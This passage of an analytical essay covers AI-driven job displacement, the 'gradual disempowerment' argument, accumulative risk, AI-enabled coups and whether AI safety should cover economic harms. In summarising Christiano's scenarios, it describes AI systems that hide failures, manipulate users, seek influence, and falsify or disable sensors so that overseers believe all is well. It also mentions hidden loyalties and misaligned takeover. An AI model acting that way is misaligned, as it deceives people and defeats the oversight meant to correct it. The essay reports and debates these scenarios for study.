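A tool that makes workers more productive doesn't always reduce the number of jobs, even in the occupation that uses it. Jason Furman, who once led the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that the council had roughly 35 staff to do. But Casey Mulligan, another former council economist, found that AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase the demand for economists. When analysis takes less work, officials can end up asking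 for more of it.

### Bargaining power and who gets the money

Dockers won compensation because they could keep ships from sailing. The call-centre clerks have less leverage, because a strike would give the retailer another reason to switch their calls to its AI system. Some workers in occupations exposed to AI do have leverage. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after striking for nearly five months in 2023, when the studios still depended on them for scripts.

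The young people employers don't hire have even less power than the clerks. They can't strike, get no severance pay and have no union vote. The nearest equivalent on the docks was the men who might have started work there in 1970, and neither coast's agreement gave them anything. Most of these young people never know which job they would have had without AI, so they are also unlikely to organise.

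Consumers received about two-thirds of the estimated gains from the tomato harvester. AT&T's subscribers did much worse, as might be expected when most had no other company to choose. Dialling saved 2.4 seconds a call, and newspapers reported that telephone rates usually rose when a city switched to it.

AI could follow either pattern. If several developers sell similar models, competition will push prices down, and the retailer and eventually its customers will keep most of the saving. If one developer is far ahead, it can charge almost as much as the wages its model replaces. The winners and losers may also live under different governments. When an American company's model replaces a call centre in Manila, the Philippine government has to deal with the unemployed clerks but cannot easily tax the developer's profits.

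### Could the escape routes close?

In all the earlier cases, displaced people or their successors could move to tasks that the machines could not do, such as typing or waiting at tables. If an AI system can learn most kinds of work, including new kinds that its own success creates, people will have far fewer such tasks to move to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider scenarios from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour, and think it very hard to predict which occupations will do well.

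Automating most of a job does not necessarily get rid of the worker. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses Amodei's May 2026 argument that if AI takes over 90% of a job, people will all work on the remaining 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend more time working out what her client wants.

Whether there would be enough of this work depends on demand. If AI does a share *a* of the work behind each sale, each sale needs only 1 − *a* as much human labour as before. Employment then stays the same only if sales grow by a factor of:

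1 / (1 − *a*)

At 50% automation, sales must double to keep the same number of workers employed, and at 90% they must grow tenfold. Sales of legal advice might grow that much, since many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, but the number of complaints about kettles will not. At 100%, no increase in sales would save the jobs, so a long period in which AI helps workers could end abruptly.

People might still have some work even if machines could do everything. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, describes an argument that most jobs would survive because they would not be worth automating. This is only mildly reassuring, because an employer would not pay a person much more than a machine would cost for the same work, and that cost could keep falling.

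### Could organisations slow it down?

Delays like AT&T's support the view that AI will change society more gradually. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace, because companies have to change their routines, professions their standards and governments their rules. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

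Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first trials of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This result may not hold for long, since models are improving fast. But Kapoor and colleagues' argument about organisations doesn't depend on it, because a hospital with a perfect diagnostic system would still have to decide who signs the diagnosis.

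Slow change helps some people more than others. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that young women could adapt partly because AT&T planned each changeover in advance and newspapers reported it, so girls still at school could learn to type instead. Older operators had the same notice but still lost out. Factory workers in the areas exposed to Chinese imports had nearly two decades to adjust, and most did not move into other sectors.

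Rebuilding a company around AI may take ten years, but a manager can leave a junior post empty immediately, so slow reorganisation doesn't protect young people from a hiring freeze. This may explain why the possible first signs of AI's effects in payroll data appear among new recruits.

New companies could also avoid the delay. AT&T had a near-monopoly in most cities, so its customers had to wait until it was ready. A new online retailer can start with an AI system and no call centre, then take customers from a competitor that is still discussing the change with its staff.

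The two positions are partly about different questions. Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with how fast AI changes work, while the argument about escape routes is about where that change ends. Organisations that change slowly could still end up needing very few people. Some observations would still make one view more convincing than the other.

| What to watch | If AI can replace labour in general | If organisations set the pace |
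|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | They start to fall behind too | Their employment holds steady for years |
| Young people who can't get exposed jobs | Their unemployment rises or their pay falls | Most find comparable work |
| Time between a model mastering a task and employers cutting staff | Months, in most industries | Years, and longest where rules or old routines are strict |
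| New and old firms in the same industry | Both cut staff as models improve | New firms need far fewer people, while old ones change little |
| New kinds of work | AI does most of it from the start | Employers hire and train people for it |

So far, steady employment among experienced workers and the lack of a clear rise in graduate unemployment fit the right-hand column better. The young workers' gap, which grew by four percentage points in a year, is harder to interpret. It could be the start of general replacement or just the easiest adjustment for a slow organisation to make. A fall in employment among experienced workers would be stronger evidence of general replacement, because a freeze on hiring 22-year-olds couldn't explain it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now plan to update their main figures every month, so they should show such a fall soon after it begins.

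## Could AI that does as it is told still cause a catastrophe?

Dockers could bargain because ports needed them. Some researchers fear that if AI did replace human labour in general, almost everyone could lose this kind of leverage as well as their wages. Companies and governments would no longer need people's work, so people could lose their influence over both, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

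An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any decline from which humanity could never recover. In the best-known scenarios, the cause is a malfunction in which a highly capable, misaligned AI system overpowers humanity. Some writers argue that AI could also cause a catastrophe while working as intended, by slowly making people unnecessary, by doing many smaller harms that add up, or by letting a few people seize power.

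### Why the economy serves people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to take it.

| Step | Claim | Does it assume that AI malfunctions? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this | No, it describes the world before AI |
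| 2 | People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need their work | No, it describes the world before AI |
| 3 | As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken | No, AI only has to do the work well |
| 4 | Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI pursues the rewards more effectively | No, provided its deployer wants the rewards |
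| 5 | Trouble in one system spreads to the others | No |
| 6 | People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves | Disputed, since critics think some people would keep power unless AI pursued aims of its own |

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has paid for labour. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for one another. A café sells coffee to an office worker because she has money, and she has money mainly because an employer needs her. If AI takes over her job, the café has no reason to serve her unless she gets money some other way.

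Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable and may even be richer than today, but most spending and investment no longer depends on what they want. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for necessities. Suppose a hectare of land earns $2,000 a year as a wheat field and $200,000 as part of a data centre. Farmers will sell their land, and bread will become more expensive even as the economy booms.

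People who watch wages for signs of trouble might get little warning. Kulveit and colleagues draw on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh to sketch a future in which wages rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI can do them all.

### Culture, the state and the links between them

Culture, in this argument, means beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Harmful ideas have always depended on people to spread and act on them, which limits the damage they can do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful now. An idea that AI systems wrote, spread and acted on would not die out with its human followers.

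Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations online, later models trained on the posts, and users could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. Sydney was a malfunction, since Microsoft did not want it, so AI companions fit the argument better. People choose them because they offer more patience than any friend can.

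Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue, as evidence of what happens without this dependence. Rulers there can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics.

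The evidence on whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil in 1969, but it was already one, and its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. There has not yet been a state that needed neither its people's work nor their taxes, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen in one.

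The economy, culture and the state can keep one another in check, as when voters make a government regulate a company, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence passing between them can also do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one of these areas can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, poverty falls, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. They can still vote, but strikes and tax revolts would no longer give them leverage.

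Nobody needs to plan any of this, and every AI system involved can meet the goals its owner set. The harm therefore comes from AI working as intended. It is also structural, because a company that held back would fall behind its rivals.

If companies that keep people in charge of major decisions grew more slowly than companies that leave everything to AI, the size of the difference would matter a great deal. If the two groups start at equal size and the cautious group grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 12%, the cautious group still has 41% of the combined business after 20 years. If the rates are 20% and 40%, it has about 4%. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate this difference in growth rates, although their conclusion depends heavily on it.

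### Smaller harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another route to catastrophe. In the familiar scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or cripples civilisation. In her "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

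Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. AI systems make more errors in the unfamiliar conditions, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

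The job losses in this story come from AI working as intended, and so does the surveillance, since governments bought the systems for that purpose. The deepfakes and the attack on the power grid are misuse, and the errors that follow are malfunctions. The story therefore supports the claim that intended operation could leave society unable to survive an attack or a failure, but not the stronger claim that intended operation alone could end civilisation.

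A toy calculation, which is not Kasirzadeh's, illustrates the slow part. Suppose AI does 2 units of damage to society each year, and society repairs a fraction *r* of all existing damage. The damage *D* changes from one year to the next as follows:

*D*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − *r*)*D*<sub>t</sub> + 2

If AI causes 2 units of new damage a year and society repairs a fraction *r* of the accumulated damage each year, the total levels off at 2/*r*. At a repair rate of 20%, damage settles at 10 units. If distrust and poverty then cut the rate to 5%, damage climbs towards 40. A society that collapses at 30 units would do so 22 years after the rate fell, even though AI never caused more than 2 units of new damage in a year.

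Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which quickly became a global emergency. The pandemic does show that a crisis can spread worldwide, but the world economy recovered, so it doesn't show that such a crisis would cause a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh also answers the complaint that her model is too complex to predict anything. She argues that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers could watch for warning signs and simulate how the harms interact. Kilian recommends simulation for structural risks too. Until someone builds a convincing simulation, Kasirzadeh's argument makes an accumulative catastrophe conceivable but gives no idea how likely it is.

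### An army that cannot refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days.

Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers to take it, officials to run it and experts to plan both. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems could eventually do all of this work. If the systems obey whoever controls them, a handful of people could take power without persuading anyone else. The danger is greatest if AI systems are loyal to a leader personally, if somebody has built a hidden loyalty into them, or if only a few people have access to the most capable ones.

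A coup that relies on AI needs systems that obey the plotters, because robot soldiers with their own aims would be no use to them. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter notes that, oddly, a successful coup would be evidence of good alignment, because the AI systems would have conquered a country and then handed it over as instructed. The commenter also thinks that attempted coups would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because plotters would have to trust their systems and could not easily use other people to check them.

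Using AI in a coup is sometimes misuse and sometimes intended use. If a general turns a company's models against the government and the company forbids this, he is misusing them. If the company's chief executive gives the order, the developer wants the harm, so the models are working as intended in the same sense as a guided weapon. A system with a hidden loyalty malfunctions from the point of view of the government that bought it, but does what the person who hid the loyalty wanted.

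Power can also become concentrated without a plot. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds Kulveit and colleagues' argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while the owners of capital and the people who control AI keep theirs. The elite would only have to let competition continue, and nobody would need to break a law, so this is a clearer case of harm from AI working as intended than a coup would be.

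### When AI delivers what people measure

An older scenario is harder to classify as AI working as intended or as malfunction. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can more easily test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice than whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goals.

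Police forces, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first the AI does this by preventing crime, but eventually it does it by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors see their profits grow, while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having the effects they wanted. People notice some of these problems and improve the measures, until the systems become too complex for them to understand. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

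The second half of the essay describes a clear case of misalignment, in which training produces AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them get it. Eventually many of them fail together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, and people cannot regain control.

Christiano treats both halves as consequences of failing to make AI try to do what people want, which would make the first half misalignment too. But he also writes that "there isn't a clean line" between a measure breaking down and a system no longer pursuing it. The deployer's intent can settle some cases. A police AI that reduces complaints without making the streets safer has hit its target, but it has malfunctioned if the police chief wanted safer streets and worked as intended if he only wanted better figures before an election. Likewise, a company's AI that increases profits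 by manipulating customers is working as intended if the company's managers know and approve.

Christiano's later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), describes how this problem could end in catastrophe. In a war game, AI-controlled drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine. Engineers respond with satellites, extra cameras and audits of the auditors. Each fix works, but over time machines also take over building and maintaining the sensors, and one day they disable or falsify all of them. The sensors then report that everything is perfect when people are actually dead or powerless.

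That ending is a malfunction, because nobody wanted false reports. But customers had good reason to be satisfied for years beforehand, so Christiano's scenario seems best treated as misalignment that people could mistake for intended operation until it was too late. He did not offer the later story as his forecast. It assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than he expects and that society handles AI more competently than he expects.

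### Would AI warn people?

Davidson thinks honest AI would stop most of this. If AI served leaders faithfully, they could ask it where events were heading and get an honest answer. Only a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, so they could probably reach an agreement, and AI could help them keep it. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

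Others are far more worried. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control to AI. Neither figure comes from a model, and the gap between them suggests how little anyone knows.

Warnings do not always produce action. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990. The comparison is imperfect, because cutting emissions involves billions of people and Davidson has in mind a few dozen leaders. Those leaders would also be protecting their own power, which is a stronger motive than protecting the climate for their grandchildren.

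Whom the AI serves also matters. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit imagines that everyone has an AI representative loyal to them. Companies and governments would have them too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces human lawyers, and her own lawyer may outwit them. If she had a cheap model and the company had an expensive one, she would probably lose. A company's AI systems could also share information and act together, which would be harder for millions of individuals with different aims.

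Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help, but that people would also need a state committed to protecting their influence. A commenter suggests that the government give every citizen an equally capable representative and have the representatives debate in a giant parliament. This proposal would deal with the inequality, but it relies on the government to run the parliament fairly after the government no longer needs its citizens.

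Some people may not want an honest adviser. Davidson, trying to make the best case for a view he doubts, imagines about 20 frontier AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Truthful models stay on sale, but fewer and fewer people choose them, and their remaining users come to seem like cranks.

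Davidson calls the flattering models misaligned, but they work as their developers and deployers intended, because the developers built them to please customers. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "aligned" means. Solving alignment would remove much of the danger if an aligned system is one that tells people unwelcome truths about their future, but much of the danger would remain if "aligned" means doing what the developer and deployer want.

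### Would owners and voters keep control?

The podcaster Rob Wiblin put an objection to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. If people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people, so humanity as a whole has no less income than before. In an economy that pays 60 cents of each dollar to workers and 40 cents to owners, full automation would send the entire dollar to owners, all of whom would be human. Davidson adds that if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and distribute the revenue to people.

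This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but it is much less comforting for people who live on their wages. A retail clerk with no savings would go from a share of the 60 cents to nothing, and Davidson accepts that economic power would become far more concentrated.

Owners might not be safe either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were human, so the case is better evidence that an elite can lose power than that humanity can.

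Legal authority can also outlast real control. The British tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King no longer decides what to tax or how to spend the money. Politicians could end up in a similar position if they sign laws that AI systems have drafted and only AI systems understand. However, the history of the monarchy gives limited support to the idea of a quiet loss of power, because kings noticed what they were losing and some fought to keep it. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688.

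People can hand decisions to AI without losing control. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could govern more wisely than people do, and that refusing to rely on it could be a grave mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A city that lets AI run its buses does not meet this test if the council can still change the routes, replace the system or hire drivers. But if the last drivers retired years ago and nobody understands the timetable, the council has less control than its legal powers suggest.

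### Would people fight back?

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as AI spreads. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that they leave most of this resistance out. Jedlička criticises both them and Kasirzadeh for describing feedback that makes matters worse and ignoring feedback that could slow or reverse the harm. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

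People also react to what they expect, as savers do when a rumour makes them empty a sound bank. Jedlička thinks the prospect of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". In the toy calculation, the repair rate would rise as people noticed the damage. Dockers who struck in 2024 and towns that oppose data centres are already reacting this way.

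The criticism is partly persuasive, because a forecast that leaves out politics will probably be wrong. But dockers can strike effectively because ports still need them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need will fade. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while people still have leverage. A country that restrained AI might also fall behind one that did not. Even the reaction Jedlička expects includes major social conflict.

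*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for voters and consumers to correct the institutions' mistakes. If institutions already serve people badly, those corrections may be weaker than assumed, and proposals that rely on them may fail.

### Can anyone measure it?

A reader of the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for its claims. That criticism still holds for much of the debate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers still need a formal framework defining gradual disempowerment, even for military AI, and that people might not notice the loss of control until they had already given up authority.

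Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws become. None of these directly measures how much influence people have. AI could produce half of GDP while voters still controlled what it did, and laws were hard to read long before computers. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful AI from harmful replacement as an open question.

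The argument is easier to check one step at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that runs from greater AI capability to widespread use, then to people losing paid work, and finally to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Capability and use have both grown quickly. So far, the employment studies have found only weak evidence of large-scale job loss, so the later steps are still speculative.

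*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar chain from a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo. People are slower than AI, so they delegate more to it, lose their own skills, and become less able to resist. Some early evidence suggests that this loss of skill can happen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that Polish doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after they had begun using AI to help find them. The share of these examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

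*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a loss of control in ordinary chatbot conversations. It counts people as at risk if a conversation could distort their view of reality, lead them to judgements that are not really their own, or get them to act against their values. Following the chatbot's advice does not count by itself. The researchers found a severe risk in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they studied. Even that rate could affect many people, because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users.

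The researchers regard gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than the effects they measured. Someone can think clearly and still have no influence over a government that doesn't need her. A closer test may become possible if some governments start to get most of their revenue from AI companies. Researchers could then check whether those governments become less responsive to their citizens than similar ones that still depend on income tax, much as Ross, Haber and Menaldo did for oil.

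## Should AI safety take on these harms?

Researchers who fear a slow loss of human influence already treat mass job displacement as a safety problem, because it might lead to that loss. Whether AI safety should also deal with job losses that lead to nothing worse is more controversial. The answer matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, a field's boundaries influence which research gets priority and which experts politicians consult.

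### The case for taking them on

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the damage to workers' livelihoods and to their control over their own lives. It cites research on online freelance markets, where posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for making images fell by 17% after image generators did. Clients can replace freelancers quickly, so these markets probably react sooner than most. Employment across the economy has changed much less.

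The losses could still become very large, which is a good reason for somebody to act, but not necessarily a safety team. A rise in interest rates can also put huge numbers of people out of work, and people don't usually call that a safety problem.

Developers can also foresee the losses, as Dario Amodei's forecast for office jobs shows, so they can't call the result an accident. But a baker who opens across the street from another bakery can foresee its losses too, and few people think she should stay closed. The developer also shares responsibility with the retailer, which decides whether to dismiss its clerks, and with the government, which decides what help the clerks get.

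Foreseeing these harms does support a narrower duty to warn people about them. Public notice of the switch to dial telephones may have helped schoolgirls choose typing over switchboard work. An AI developer that kept its forecasts secret would deny today's students the same chance to plan.

The third argument is that success against malfunction can increase displacement. Suppose the retailer's 400 clerks handle two million complaints a year. They cost $12 million, or $6 a complaint, while the AI system costs $2 million, or $1 a complaint. Let *w* be the clerks' cost per complaint, *c* the system's cost, *p* the share of complaints it gets wrong and *L* the average cost of a mistake. Replacing the clerks pays only if:

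*c* + *pL* ≤ *w*, which simplifies to *p* ≤ (*w* − *c*)/*L*

If a mistake costs $100, the system has to get no more than 5% of complaints wrong. At an error rate of 8%, it would cost $9 a complaint, so the retailer keeps its clerks. If the developer halves the error rate to 4%, the cost falls to $5 and all 400 clerks lose their jobs. The system also makes 80,000 mistakes a year, whereas it made none when the retailer wasn't using it. (Clerks make mistakes too, which this calculation leaves out.)

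The example shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. Some safety work has no such effect, since training a model to refuse help with a pathogen doesn't make it better at answering complaints. A cheaper model would change the retailer's decision just as a more accurate one did, so the argument applies to AI progress in general. The argument also doesn't justify leaving a system unreliable, as Raji and colleagues' cases of false fraud accusations show. But a developer that reduces errors can't assume it has reduced the total harm.

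### How far can the word stretch?

Engineers traditionally call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how AI researchers and governments have widened the word to cover new kinds of harm, such as social injustice, and milder ones, such as lower emotional wellbeing. It compares this with "bullying", which once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child and now includes adults who shun a colleague. The paper doesn't judge whether the wider meaning of safety is better, but it warns that the word stops being useful if everything is a safety issue.

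Others object to a broad definition of safety. After the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to deal with discrimination and layoffs.

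Albergotti's comparison with OSHA is a good argument for specialisation. But OSHA can ignore layoffs because other offices in its parent department, the US Department of Labor, oversee unemployment insurance and retraining. An AI company's safety team can give the same reason only if somebody else is dealing with the harms it ignores.

People had also broadened the meaning of "safety" long before anyone tried to make it cover job losses. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as one of its new meanings. A researcher who calls a future superintelligence a safety problem can't consistently exclude unemployment on the grounds that traditional safety engineers don't study it.

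Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI, explicitly including economic harm. They say this still excludes a lot, such as work on whether power is legitimate, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish. By their definition, research into preventing the clerks' dismissal would be safety work, but research into what the retailer owes them afterwards might belong to another field.

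They also argue that the current boundary separates problems with the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. This argument is persuasive for hate speech, but less so for lost jobs. A researcher could not remove a comparable cause of the clerks' dismissal from the model without making it worse at its task.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) review 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and argue that AI safety should be a broader field. They found that much of the research deals with practical problems in existing systems, most commonly errors and unusual cases in the data. They worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction drives away researchers, misleads the public and makes people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

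Yet nearly all of the eight types of risk they identify are malfunctions or attacks, so harm from a refund system that works perfectly would hardly appear in their broader field. This may be partly because they searched for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and excluded those that showed no clear need for safe AI algorithms. An economist's paper on AI and wages was unlikely to be included. The review is good evidence that AI safety is about more than extinction, but it gives little support for adding harms from AI that works as intended.

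### Why stop at psychological harm?

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which safety covers psychological as well as physical harm, but not systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities, social structures or ecosystems. It puts economic harm under "ethical AI", a wider category that contains safe AI.

They draw the line there for two reasons. The first is that safety methods are unsuited to systemic harm. An assessor has to identify a risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and judge whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so assessors can't do any of this with confidence, and testing a model's outputs won't directly reveal the harm. The second reason, which Tasioulas and Albergotti also gave, is that including these harms would give the field too much to do and make its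 central idea vague.

Fearnley and colleagues think psychological harm avoids both problems. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 set a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological". Psychologists have ways to measure distress, which engineers can add to their existing tools. One such tool is the bow-tie diagram, which puts an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive messages. The event's causes go on the left and its consequences, including distress, go on the right. Engineers then add barriers on each side, such as more testing before release and limits on how long people can use the chatbot.

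The compromise covers some harm from AI that works as intended. Fearnley and colleagues discuss Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out faster. The retailer's clerks could also burn out if it kept 50 of them for the complaints its system couldn't settle, and they spent every day with the angriest customers. A safety assessment would have to consider their exhaustion, but not the wages that the other 350 lost. It is less clear whether the assessment should consider a dismissed clerk's depression, which is a psychological harm caused by an economic loss.

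The objection about methods is only partly right. An engineer could draw a bow-tie diagram with the closure of the call centre in the middle. The causes, an accurate, cheap system and competition from other retailers, would go on the left, and the consequences, lost pay and illness, on the right. Notice and severance pay would be sensible barriers on the right, but any barrier on the left that keeps all the clerks employed also removes the retailer's saving. The method fails for the fall in other clerks' wages across the city, because there is no single event to put in the middle.

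### Can a developer prevent the harm and keep the benefit?

The retailer saves $10 million a year because it stops paying the clerks it dismisses. A safety team that prevented the dismissals would also prevent the saving. This is a much stronger objection than the one about methods, but it doesn't apply to every harm. The retailer could give its remaining clerks some easy complaints each day to prevent burnout and still keep most of the benefit.

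Developers might also be able to reduce how many workers each productivity gain displaces. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that Peter McCrory's team at Anthropic wants to test whether the company can direct its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. McCrory said, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not". A system that drafted replies for clerks to check might let the retailer answer more complaints with the same staff. But if a competing developer's system saved more money by replacing the clerks entirely, the retailer would have a reason to buy that system instead.

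It is also unclear who gave Anthropic the right to choose which workers to protect. The retailer can decide whom it employs, but a developer has no such authority over other companies' staff. If Anthropic withheld a customer-service product but sold one for law firms, it would protect clerks' jobs and put paralegals' jobs at risk without either group having a say in the decision.

A developer can't avoid these choices entirely, because it already decides which tasks to train its models for and what to charge. Its lack of a mandate is a good reason not to let it decide an occupation's future in private, but doesn't justify withholding what it knows about job losses.

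### Scarce attention and permanent harm

Attention and money are limited, and some malfunctions could do permanent harm. If a misaligned system killed everyone, nobody could correct the mistake. A government that neglected unemployed clerks for five years could still start helping them, though some would already have lost their homes.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broad field wouldn't have to neglect catastrophes. Work on them would lose its automatic priority and compete with other projects on how much harm it was likely to prevent. They suspect this work wouldn't rank above the other projects.

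This suspicion is doubtful by their own test. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average, and few employment programmes could match that. But nobody can tell whether a particular project reduces the risk by that much or not at all. Expanding AI safety to cover every kind of harm would not settle this disagreement.

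Irreversibility is a reason to prioritise catastrophes, whatever their cause. It doesn't justify putting all malfunctions first, because most of them, like the $900 refund for a kettle, are easy to put right. Some harm from working AI could also be hard to undo. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the judgements of more than 270 experts, one comment describes the centralisation of power as hard to reverse by technical means alone, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Like Kasirzadeh, Bales (2025) suggests in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that smaller harms could combine into a catastrophe.

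*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, distinguished present-day safety problems from ethical ones, but warned that ethical problems in governing AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. That risk gives safety researchers a reason to study displacement that might lead to catastrophe, but much less reason to study the clerks' case if the harm goes no further than lost wages and a few hard years.

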